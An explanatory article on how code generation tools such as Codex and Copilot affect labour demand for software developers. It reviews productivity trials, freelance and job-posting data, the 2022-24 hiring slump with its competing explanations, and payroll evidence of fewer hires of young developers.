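# How code generation models change labour demand and employment for software developers

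## The 2022 question of whether coding tools replace programmers or raise demand for them

Code generation models are language models that write, complete, explain or repair code. Programmers use them through coding assistants, which suggest code and answer questions inside the editor, or through coding agents, which carry out whole programming tasks over many steps. Labour economists have not settled how these tools affect demand for software developers. A tool is a substitute for a group of workers if it lowers demand for them, and a complement if it raises demand for them. The same tool can substitute for one group of developers and complement another.

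The question took shape around Codex, which OpenAI built by further training its GPT-3 language model on public code from the code-sharing site GitHub. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex on 164 short Python problems, which they wrote by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many existing ones. Some of the problems were about as hard as a simple job interview question. Codex received a function's name and a plain description of what it should do, and automatic tests checked whether its code worked. With one try per problem, Codex solved 28.8%, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 tries per problem, Codex produced at least one working answer for 70.2%. It had trouble when a description strung many operations together. As of late 2026, coding agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

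### OpenAI's agenda of March 2022

On 3 March 2022 OpenAI published a plan for studying what such models would do to the economy. Manning, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Research Agenda for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Code Generation Models*, invited outside researchers to work with the company and its customers on six topics, one of which was employment. They asked five questions about it:

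- What does adopting Codex do to the demand for human coding labour?
- What does it do to the demand for people in roles that involve no coding?
- Which human coding tasks is Codex most likely to take over, and where does that labour go?
- What new tasks does Codex bring into production, and what skills do they require?
- What does it do to the quality of jobs?

They left the question open. Codex might come to replace people in a growing share of coding tasks, or it might raise demand for those who review code in detail, test it or bring expertise in sales and logistics. Their one conjecture, offered only as an example, was that demand might fall for entry-level coders and others with rote, repetitive coding tasks while rising for senior engineers and managers. In that case, they wrote, one would want to know what happens to wages and to people's chances of moving between jobs.

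The agenda's fourth question, about new tasks, rests on the idea that technology displaces people from some tasks but also creates others in which they have the advantage. Economists call this creation of tasks the reinstatement effect. Manning and colleagues expected it to appear as demand for writing good prompts, debugging Codex's output and specialised quality checks. Reinstatement can be too weak to offset displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

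To gather evidence, Manning and colleagues proposed giving Codex to randomly chosen workers, teams or firms and comparing their labour demand with that of the rest. They also wanted to track how the make-up of teams changed as firms adopted Codex, monitor job postings for tasks that required skill with it, and build better tests for matching a model's capabilities to the tasks in a job.

Manning and colleagues also had a safety reason to study the question, because they treated economic harm as part of AI safety, under the heading of "socio-economic safety". They thought that Codex as it stood did not threaten large-scale disruption but that later models could, and they wanted working methods of measurement before those models arrived. They cited research linking job loss to long-term losses of earnings, worse health, family disruption and poorer schooling for the workers' children, and research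 linking sharp changes in labour demand to social unrest. OpenAI decided who could use Codex and for what, so evidence about jobs could affect whether, when and how the company released a model, as well as public policy.

### Why faster coding does not settle the employment question

Writing code is only part of a developer's job. Chen and colleagues noted in 2021 that engineers also confer with coworkers, write design specifications and upgrade old systems, and that someone has to prompt the model and check its output. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer spends 40% of the week writing code and a tool halves that time. The same work now takes 80% of a week, so the developer is 25% more productive.

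Even a firm figure of 25% leaves open whether the employer will want more developers or fewer. A simple piece of accounting helps here, which comes from Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, a study of firms that adopted GitHub Copilot. The labour a firm needs from some group, say junior software engineers, equals the firm's total volume of software work, times the share of that work it gives to the group, divided by the group's productivity. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

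*change in log labour = change in log scale of software work + change in log share of tasks given to the group − change in log productivity*

The scale of software work can grow because cheaper development makes more projects worth doing. Each group's share of the work can also change, for instance when a senior engineer uses the tool for work that would once have gone to a junior. Productivity has a minus sign because a faster worker needs less time for the same workload. Productivity can also fall if checking and debugging generated code takes longer than writing it by hand.

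This is an identity, true by definition, so it predicts nothing, but it can be used to work out what a given comparison can reveal. Employment data alone show only the sum of the three terms. Comparing junior and senior engineers inside the same firm removes the scale term, which is common to both, and leaves the differences in shares and productivity. That isolates the shift between the two groups but cannot show whether the firm's demand for developers as a whole rose or fell.

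How far the scale of work grows depends largely on the elasticity of demand for software, the percentage by which the amount bought rises when the price falls by 1%. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, works through the simplest case, in which labour is the only cost, wages stay constant, and competition forces firms to pass every saving on to customers. If developers become 25% more productive, the same software needs 1/1.25 = 0.8 times the labour, and its price falls by 20%. Customers then buy 0.8^(−e) times as much software, where e is the elasticity, so employment becomes 0.8 × 0.8^(−e) = 0.8^(1−e) times its original level.

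| Elasticity (e) | Software bought | Developers employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up about 12% | down about 11% |
| 1 | up 25% | unchanged |
| 2 | up about 56% | up 25% |

The same tool, with the same effect on each developer, can therefore shrink the occupation by a ninth or enlarge it by a quarter. The result also depends on how much of the saving firms pass on to customers. If they keep half of it as profit, the price falls by only 10%, and with an elasticity of 2, employment falls by about 1% instead of rising by 25%.

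Second, total employment can rise while employment in one group falls. In the bottom row of the table, employment of developers as a whole rises by 25%. If juniors' share of the software work also fell from 30% to 20%, with everyone equally productive, employment of juniors would fall by about 17% and employment of everyone else would rise by about 43%. The 2022 conjecture about entry-level coders and senior engineers could therefore hold whether the profession grows or shrinks.

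It is unclear which row of the table software belongs in, but history gives some reason to think that elasticity can be high when a product is still expensive relative to what people would like to do with it. Bessen estimated elasticity for three American industries. It fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. His explanation is that early on, most possible uses cost more than they are worth to the buyer, so each fall in price brings in many new ones. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills took on more people. Once customers had most of the cloth they wanted, further productivity gains reduced employment.

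The elasticity of demand for software may well be higher after several years than in the first, because companies initially work from budgets and product plans made before code became cheaper. Given time, they can develop new products and serve customers who could not pay the old price. For this reason, Crane and Soto (2026), in the Federal Reserve study *AI and Coder Employment*, consider rising employment more likely in the long run than in the short run. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) likewise describes how lower costs make more applications worth building, but leaves open whether demand will grow proportionally more than costs fall. Over decades, the saturation Bessen describes tends to lower elasticity. A fall in developer employment in the first year or two after a tool arrives would therefore be weak evidence about where employment will settle.

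The rule that an elasticity above 1 protects jobs also has a limit, which matters more as agents replace assistants. Bessen's model covers technology that makes workers more productive, and he notes that demand for the product no longer helps workers once machines replace them completely. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers can fill jobs themselves. Unemployment among humans rises by 7.2 percentage points with an elasticity of 1.5, by 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4, and by a statistically uncertain 0.3 points with an elasticity of 8. AI fills new positions when firms can grow enough, and otherwise takes existing ones. At the lowest elasticity, reduced hiring accounts for more of the lost human jobs than layoffs do. These figures depend on the model's chosen settings and are not estimates for software, but they suggest that protecting jobs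 requires a higher elasticity when a tool can do a whole job than when it only speeds up a worker.

### Hires, postings, exposure and the meaning of "junior"

Much of the disagreement about developers' jobs arises because studies count different things. Headcount is the number of people a firm employs on a given date, hires are the people who join during a period, and separations are those who leave. Hires can fall a good deal before headcount changes much. The average firm in Raymond and Dillon's sample employed 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month. If such a firm cut its hiring by 10% and people left at the usual rate, it would be about 21 people short after a year, or 2.6% of its technical staff, which a researcher could easily miss. Headcount among workers aged 22 to 25 responds faster to changes in hiring, because everyone in that group ages out of it within four years and only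 newcomers replace them.

A job posting records what an employer says it wants, but the employer may hire somebody different or never fill the post, so postings are a poor guide to how many people have work. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) argue in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* that postings can give an early signal of a change in a firm's plans, because a firm can rewrite an advertisement more quickly and cheaply than it can reorganise a team or cut staff.

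AI exposure scores measure how far an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do or with what people use it for. The best-known version, from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on top of one, could cut the time it takes by at least half without loss of quality. Three of the four authors had also worked on the 2022 agenda. Their score does not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them, and they did not forecast when anyone would adopt the technology. A developer at a bank that bans coding assistants gets the same score as one at a start-up that relies on them. Crane and Soto compared this measure with one based on how people use Anthropic's Claude models and found notable disagreement, though both rank coders among the most exposed occupations.

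Raymond and Dillon measure adoption by employer, counting a firm as an adopter from the first month in which it holds at least one Copilot licence. Comparing exposed occupations with unexposed ones also picks up anything else that hit developers in the same months, such as a slump in the technology industry. Comparing adopters with other firms avoids some of that, but firms that buy new tools early may already have been growing at a different pace.

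"Junior" has no agreed meaning. Researchers who work with payroll records usually define it by age and look at workers from 22 to 25. Raymond and Dillon define it by job level, using data from Revelio Labs, a company that assembles career histories largely from LinkedIn profiles. They count the bottom two grades, which cover interns, trainees and early-career staff. Westby and colleagues count a job as junior if the advertisement asks for three years of experience or fewer. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, sorts postings by their responsibilities and required training. Entry level typically means no more than one year of experience, mid-level two to four years, and senior five or more.

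These groups overlap less than one might expect. A 32-year-old who retrains and takes a first programming job is junior by level but is not counted among workers aged 22 to 25. Westby and colleagues class an advertisement asking for three years' experience as junior, while Indeed would typically class it as mid-level. Only 4.5% of Indeed's software development postings were entry-level in the first quarter of 2026, so a large percentage change in that group can involve few jobs.

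## Developer hiring falls while coding gets faster, 2022 to 2024

Manning and colleagues wanted researchers to give Codex to randomly chosen workers, teams or firms and measure the effect on labour demand. Researchers soon ran such experiments on workers and teams, but measured speed instead. Over the same period, employers sharply reduced developer hiring. Faster coding may not explain the reduction, because hiring began to fall before any coding assistant built for companies was on sale, and at a time when the whole technology industry was doing badly.

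### How much faster coding became

In May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot's general release, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 programmers through the freelance site Upwork and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). They gave Copilot, which then ran on Codex, to 45 of the programmers at random and let the other 50 use anything else, including internet search. The clock stopped when the code passed twelve automatic tests. In each group 35 people finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 21% to 89%, because there were so few participants.

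*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses experiments that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran on their own staff in 2022 and 2023. These experiments are more realistic than short exercises that come with their own tests, which suit code generation models better than most paid work does. Each company randomly chose which developers would get Copilot earlier. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed about 26% more tasks a week, measured in pull requests, which are packages of code changes that developers submit for review. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the data are consistent with gains from about 6% to 46%. The range is wide partly because developers were slow to adopt Copilot. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers who were offered it signed up in the first two weeks.

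In one trial in early 2025, by contrast, AI slowed down experienced developers working on code they knew well. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran the trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

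More recent estimates suggest that AI now speeds developers up rather than slowing them down. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that AI cut the time per task by 18% for ten developers from the original trial and by 4% for 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. The true savings are probably larger, because some developers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. In a METR (2026) survey published that May, respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The earlier trial gives some reason to distrust such self-reports, and METR itself gives reasons to doubt the size of these estimates.

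*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026) suggests that the 26% gain and the 19% slowdown can both be right, because the tools may save time on new code but save less time or slow developers down on mature projects. None of the studies it reviewed was designed to test this.

None of these trials measures employment. The participants already had jobs, contracts or projects of their own, and the researchers recorded time per task or tasks per person. These measurements help estimate the productivity term in the accounting identity, but not the scale of software work or each group's share of it. Pull requests are also a flawed measure of productivity because, as Becker and colleagues point out, a developer can split the same work into more of them.

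The trials also did not measure who gets hired. Both Peng and colleagues and Cui and colleagues found signs that less experienced developers gained more from Copilot, and Peng and colleagues suggested that this could help people start software careers. That could happen if employers hire more novices because they are more productive, but employers could also decide that the novices they already have are enough.

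### Freelance programming after ChatGPT

Online freelance markets offered an early look at demand, since a client who uses ChatGPT instead of a freelancer does not post the job. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) took 1.4 million jobs posted on a large global platform between July 2021 and July 2023 and sorted them by the skills clients asked for. They compared the change in posts for each kind of work with the change for data entry, video and audio jobs, which they expected ChatGPT to affect less.

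Relative to that comparison group, posts for software, app and web development fell 20.6% in the eight months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, while posts for writing fell 30.4% and posts for engineering fell 10.4%. Posts in the comparison group also fell. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, also found that demand and completed transactions for programming-related work fell on a large online labour market after ChatGPT's release.

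Two further results make it more likely that clients were replacing freelancers with AI. Job posts fell more in the kinds of work where Google searches pairing the job with ChatGPT had risen more, though the comparison covered only six kinds of work. In the version of the study published in 2025, Demirci and colleagues also found that the remaining writing and coding posts were more complex and better paid, as one would expect if clients had started doing the simple jobs themselves.

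The weak point is the comparison group. A technology downturn might well reduce demand for new websites more than demand for data entry, and the 20.6% would include any such difference. Demirci and colleagues knew of this risk and excluded blockchain and cryptocurrency work, where industry troubles were driving demand, but they kept ordinary web development.

This market is also very different from salaried employment. The study covers fixed-price jobs, which a client can stop posting at no cost and without dismissing anyone. A company that employs developers to keep its systems running for years risks much more if it cuts too many of them.

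### The slump in postings

Salaried developers fared worse than the freelance figures suggest. The index of US software development postings on Indeed stood at 66 on 7 February 2025, compared with 100 on 1 February 2020. That month, Gergely calculated in *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, that there had been 3.5 times as many vacancies at the mid-2022 peak. These figures imply a peak index of about 230 and a fall of roughly 70%. Crane and Soto note that openings fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023 and were mostly flat from 2024.

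Postings across all occupations were 10% above their 2020 level in February 2025, so the fall in developer postings was not part of a general collapse in hiring. Indeed's coverage is incomplete. Gergely found 663 Microsoft jobs of all kinds on the site when Microsoft itself was advertising more than 1,000 with "software" in the listing. He trusts the direction of the series more than its coverage of start-ups and the largest technology companies.

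The timing makes it hard to blame AI for the start of the slump. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), which uses a different source, the job-postings database Lightcast, found that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. ChatGPT appeared that November, and GitHub launched the company version of Copilot in January 2023. Hiring also slowed at firms that never adopted Copilot. In Raymond and Dillon's sample, the average monthly hiring rate at these firms fell from 2.7% in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024.

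### Interest rates, the pandemic and a tax rule

In March 2022 the US Federal Reserve began its fastest series of interest rate rises in four decades. Higher rates make it more expensive to pay developers now for a product that will earn money later, and they reduce the venture capital that start-ups depend on. Iscenko and Curto Millet think higher rates explain the fall in hiring better than AI does. About 38% of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with fewer than 2% of workers in the least exposed occupations. They consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Postings for the exposed occupations had also fallen more steeply in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

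A payroll study found that after November 2022 employment fell among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Almost half of the fall for software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. In a response to the study, Iscenko and Curto Millet doubt that companies could have bought the tools, secured their data and reorganised work within about six months. OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT Enterprise, with its assurances about company data, until August 2023. At the end of that year, fewer than 10% of large US businesses planned to use AI in producing goods or services over the next six months.

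A hiring freeze can produce the same pattern even if AI has no effect. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for one year nobody joins and nobody loses a job. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter as its oldest members turn 26, while older age groups stay level. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior postings in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and that the junior decline levelled off sooner, which is consistent with a general freeze.

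Both are economists at Google, which sells AI tools and has an interest in the answer, but anyone can check the dates. Their case is strongest on how the slump began and weaker on 2023 and 2024, partly because employers could react to AI before adopting it. Crane and Soto point out that hiring and firing are costly, so a firm that expects AI to take over some work soon may stop recruiting before its productivity rises. Gergely also attributes most of the drop to interest rates, but he adds that they do not explain why very profitable companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google slowed their hiring. He suspects that uncertainty about AI led some large employers to wait and see.

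Over-hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the fall in hiring that interest rates do not. Among the sectors Gergely compared, job postings more than doubled by 2022 only in software, so much of the later fall reversed that rise. Crane and Soto looked at industries where more than a tenth of workers are coders. Employment in them grew by 3.8% a year before the pandemic and by 4.7% a year from February 2020 to October 2022, then shrank by 1% a year. By mid-2025 it was about where its pre-pandemic growth would have put it. People had gone back to spending money offline after the lockdowns, and advertising revenue fell at Google and Meta in 2022.

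Also in 2022, a provision of the 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act began requiring US companies to spread the deduction for domestic research and development over five years instead of taking it all at once. Developers' salaries usually count as research and development, so a start-up that spent everything it earned on developers could owe tax on a profit it did not have. How much hiring this prevented is unclear, and the two studies that Crane and Soto cite disagree on whether companies cut their research spending. The tax change cannot have been the main cause of the decline in postings, because they fell similarly in Britain and France, as Gergely observes.

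### Did the industry slow, or the occupation?

Crane and Soto tested whether something specific to coding caused the slump by checking whether coders' share of the jobs in each industry fell. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom should have hurt everyone who works at a software company roughly equally, including recruiters and sales staff, so they should have left that share about the same.

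Crane and Soto started from O*NET, a US government database that rates how important computer programming is to different occupations on a scale from 1 to 5. They counted an occupation as coding if it scored above 2.76. These occupations held about 3.7% of American jobs in 2022. Software developers, computer scientists and web developers make up about 70% of the group, and the rest includes database administrators and some physicists. O*NET has no programming score for software developers, so Crane and Soto gave them a 4 based on census surveys, in which many developers describe their work as coding. They then tracked the group's monthly employment in the Current Population Survey, the government's household survey.

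Next they calculated how coder employment would have moved if coders had remained a constant share of the jobs in every industry:

*predicted growth in coder jobs = the sum, over all industries, of (the share of coders who work in that industry × the growth of that industry's other jobs)*

Suppose that 60% of coders work in software firms, where other jobs grow by 1%, and 40% work in banks, where other jobs grow by 4%. Predicted growth in coder jobs is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.2%. If coder jobs grow by only 1%, the 1.2-point shortfall is specific to the occupation. Crane and Soto left coders out of each industry's growth rate because a fall in coder hiring would otherwise lower the benchmark used to measure it.

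| Industries | Growth in coder jobs a year before November 2022 | Change in growth afterwards | Change after the industry control |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9% | −3.9 points | −3.2 points |
| More than 10% coders | 6.1% | −6.2 points | −3.6 points |
| Other industries | 3.9% | −2.0 points | −3.0 points |

Coder employment kept growing after November 2022, but only by about 1% a year. Weakness in the industries that employ coders explains about a sixth of the overall slowdown, and somewhat more than two fifths of the slowdown in the industries that depend on coders most. The rest, about 3 percentage points a year, is a fall in coders' share of jobs in their industries. In the other industries, adjusting for growth in non-coder jobs makes the slowdown larger, because those jobs grew faster than before while growth in coder jobs slowed.

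Employment can rise 1% a year even as postings fall 70%. Vacancies were unusually plentiful in 2022, and employers also advertise to replace people who leave. Workers are less willing to quit in a weak market, as Iscenko and Curto Millet note, so employers have fewer jobs to refill.

Crane and Soto also ran their calculation on the occupations least exposed to AI and found no clear change after November 2022, except when they left out 2022 and 2023. The method also gives sensible results on older data. The number of bank teller jobs stayed roughly the same after 1980 while banking grew, and the method measures this as a large shift away from tellers, as expected after cash machines took over part of their work. Cash machines may also have helped banking grow by making branches cheaper to open, but the method cannot detect that effect. It also could not detect whether cheaper software made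 an industry grow, which is how elastic demand would protect coders' jobs.

Crane and Soto's result is good evidence against the idea that only the industry slowed. It is much weaker evidence that AI was responsible, because their control removes only shocks that change all jobs in an industry by the same proportion. It might not remove the effect of the tax rule, which bears directly on developers' salaries. It might also miss some of the effect of interest rates, if software companies responded to them by cancelling new products while keeping the staff who sell and support the old ones. Crane and Soto see some evidence against the tax explanation in industries with few coders, where the rule should have mattered less but the slowdown is still 3 points. On pandemic over-hiring, they find that coder employment in late 2022 had only just returned to its earlier trend, so there was no obvious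 surplus of coders across the economy.

The timing of the slowdown does not show whether AI caused it, either. Crane and Soto measured from November 2022 because ChatGPT was released that month, but the slowdown would look much the same whatever had caused it. When they ran a statistical test for breaks without specifying a date, they found one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. They suspect that the test combined the effect of the pandemic ending with a later effect of AI. On their chart, the gap between actual and predicted employment widens substantially only in mid-2024, which would be consistent with employers taking time to learn what the tools could do.

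The estimate also depends on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half lost statistical significance. They found no break in coders' average wages, although a shift towards older, better-paid staff could hide one.

Taken at face value, 3 points a year for three years comes to roughly 500,000 coding jobs that would otherwise have existed. Crane and Soto, whose views are their own and not the Federal Reserve's, do not interpret this as 500,000 jobs that AI has eliminated from the economy. Many of the people who would have held those jobs will have found work in other occupations, some perhaps in management jobs that now involve more coding. Crane and Soto also cannot tell whether employers hired less because developers had already become more productive or because employers expected them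 to.

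## Payroll records show a gap between young and experienced workers, from 2025

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could wipe out about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Some people thought employers were already cutting back on junior staff because of AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) quotes a recruiter who told the Wall Street Journal that July that marketing agencies had "all but stopped requesting entry-level staff". In September Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, saw some effect of AI on new graduates but found it "hard to say how big it is". Others blamed weak hiring on an uncertain economy, the end of the pandemic boom and offshoring.

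Most of this was forecast or anecdote. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) cited Amodei's prediction and set out to check such fears against payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. Iscenko and Curto Millet were responding to this study when they blamed interest rates.

### What happened to young developers

The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for US firms that employ more than 26 million people. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) published a new version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with data to June. It follows firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 and counts their full-time staff, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. "Young" means aged 22 to 25. The records cover enough people to study one age group in one occupation, while the government's monthly household survey is too small for this.

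The first version, from August 2025, put employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 almost 20% below its late-2022 peak. The new version charts developers by age but doesn't state a figure. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard still showed large declines for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for older ones.

Large firms and workers in occupations exposed to AI make up a larger share of the sample than of the American economy. The sample's total employment grew 6.3% from November 2022 to June 2026, twice as fast as national payrolls. It also leaves out firms founded after January 2021, so if young developers join new start-ups instead of banks, their jobs appear to have been lost. Results are similar when Brynjolfsson and colleagues let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP has few clients with fewer than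 ten employees, so the sample still includes few small start-ups.

### How the headline went from 13% to 19%

The study's best-known numbers are about exposed occupations in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* and divided them into fifths. The most exposed fifth includes software developers, customer service representatives, accountants, receptionists and chief executives. The least exposed fifth includes cleaners, dishwashers and plumbers.

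From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed fifths was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew about 10%.

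Half of the difference therefore comes from growth in less exposed jobs. The difference would widen if care agencies hired more young home health aides, even if nothing changed for young accountants or programmers. There is also no sign of mass job loss. Across all ages, employment grew about 4% in the most exposed fifth, compared with 6% in the whole sample.

Developers hardly affect the result. In a related comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell 19.3 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, or 19.0 points with all computer occupations left out. This is good evidence that a slump in technology jobs does not explain the pattern. It also means that the 19% figure is not an estimate for developers.

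The headline has risen with each version of the study, but the method changed too:

| Version | Data to | Headline shortfall | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Controls for changes at each firm |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Controls for changes at each firm |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Simple comparison, no controls |

By the simple method, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025, so it widened by 4 points in eleven months, not 6. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*, reports from the dashboard that young workers' employment in highly exposed occupations fell by 2.8% in the year to April 2024 and by more than 4% a year after that.

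The earlier method compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that affects a firm's whole workforce equally, such as a loss of funding. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now prefer the simple comparison because it requires no modelling choices, but the estimates with firm controls have also become weaker. Since the first version, they have improved the matching of ADP job codes to exposure scores and filled in missing occupation codes from workers' own histories. Under the August 2025 rules for which firms to include, the decline for the most exposed fifth is now 5.3 log points instead of 11.7 (a log point is roughly 1%) and is no longer statistically significant. The decline for the next fifth is now 12.8 log points, compared with 10.5 before. When they include smaller firms, both declines are significant, at 6.8 and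 11.3 log points.

This matters for developers in particular because they are in the most exposed fifth, where the estimate shrank. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say that the sensitivity raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

### Fewer hires, automated tasks and steady pay

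Employers opened the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Since 2022, both hiring and separations have fallen at all ages. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, while hiring in the two groups diverged.

Iscenko and Curto Millet's point about hiring freezes applies here, since the youngest group shrinks as its members age if nobody joins it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms cut hiring in exposed jobs by more than this would explain. They also find a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that need no degree, where people in exposed and unexposed occupations start work at more similar ages. This is good evidence against a freeze across the whole economy as the explanation, but weaker evidence against a freeze that mainly affected office jobs, which would produce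 much the same pattern without AI.

The study's most direct evidence of substitution comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies conversations with Claude by task and by how people use the answers. Telling Claude to format a document counts as automation, while asking it to explain an idea or check a database query counts as complementary use. In occupations where the automation measure was one standard deviation higher, young workers' employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower, holding complementary use and overall use constant. The association weakens steadily with age. Complementary use has no clear association with young workers' employment, but it is associated with growth of about 2 points for workers over 40.

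Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. But the labels describe conversations, not jobs, and they don't fit programming well. Someone who pastes in one error message after another while Claude repairs a script is labelled as automating, although a developer may do that all day and remain fully employed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge gained through practice. New graduates have mostly textbook knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, but the relationship is no longer statistically significant after controlling for education.

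Base pay changed little. Wages often adjust slowly, so young workers' pay may not fall right away even if employers want fewer of them. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income. Young developers' base pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT's release, though the difference later narrowed. One possible reason is that firms mainly stopped hiring lower-paid engineers, which would raise the average for those who remained. Another is that fewer young people were looking for these jobs, in which case weak demand would not fully explain the employment gap.

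### Other explanations for the gap

The relative decline in exposed occupations began before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, because office work held up better in the pandemic. This relative employment then fell about 30 points by mid-2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the first 13 points of the fall only reversed the pandemic gain. A simple reversal should have ended in late 2022, when relative employment was back at its 2018–2019 level, but the decline continued for more than three years.

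That is a good argument against a temporary pandemic effect, but it doesn't show that AI is the lasting cause, and it doesn't explain the early part of the decline. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the three economists found in a February 2026 update that the declines become statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of controls. The lab thinks causes other than AI probably drove the earlier declines. It thereby concedes much of what Iscenko and Curto Millet said about 2022 and 2023, and the later widening of the gap is the better evidence for an AI effect.

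#### Education

Controlling for education weakens the result more than any other check. Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, and the pandemic disrupted the schooling of people who recently started work. If employers find new graduates less well prepared, they may hire fewer of them regardless of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 points to 9 and is only marginally significant. In their larger sample of firms, it shrinks from 19 points to 6 and is not significant.

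They reply that education may be part of how AI affects jobs. If AI is best at the knowledge that degrees teach, then controlling for education removes some of AI's effect. They treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment also fell in those exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, so poor preparation of graduates cannot be the whole explanation.

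Software development more closely resembles the occupations where over 70% of workers have degrees. Employment fell in that group overall, and exposure to AI made much less difference. Employment of young developers may therefore have fallen because of something that affected graduate jobs generally, and the exposure scores do little to distinguish that from an effect of AI.

#### National surveys

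The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell 2.2 points relative to the least exposed, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The comparable figure from ADP is 13.2 points.

Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing better than others. A change in how the Census Bureau weights respondents may also explain part of it. In professional services, information and finance, the survey shows a gap of 21.3 points, close to the 23.1 in ADP, although the survey's interval is wide, from about 7 to 35 points. Many developers work in these industries, so the disagreement weakens claims about developers less than claims about young people in general.

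#### Remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) used online professional profiles and job postings and found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened considerably once it accounted for remote work. Jobs that can be done from home also tend to be exposed to AI, and juniors may be harder to train when their colleagues are at home.

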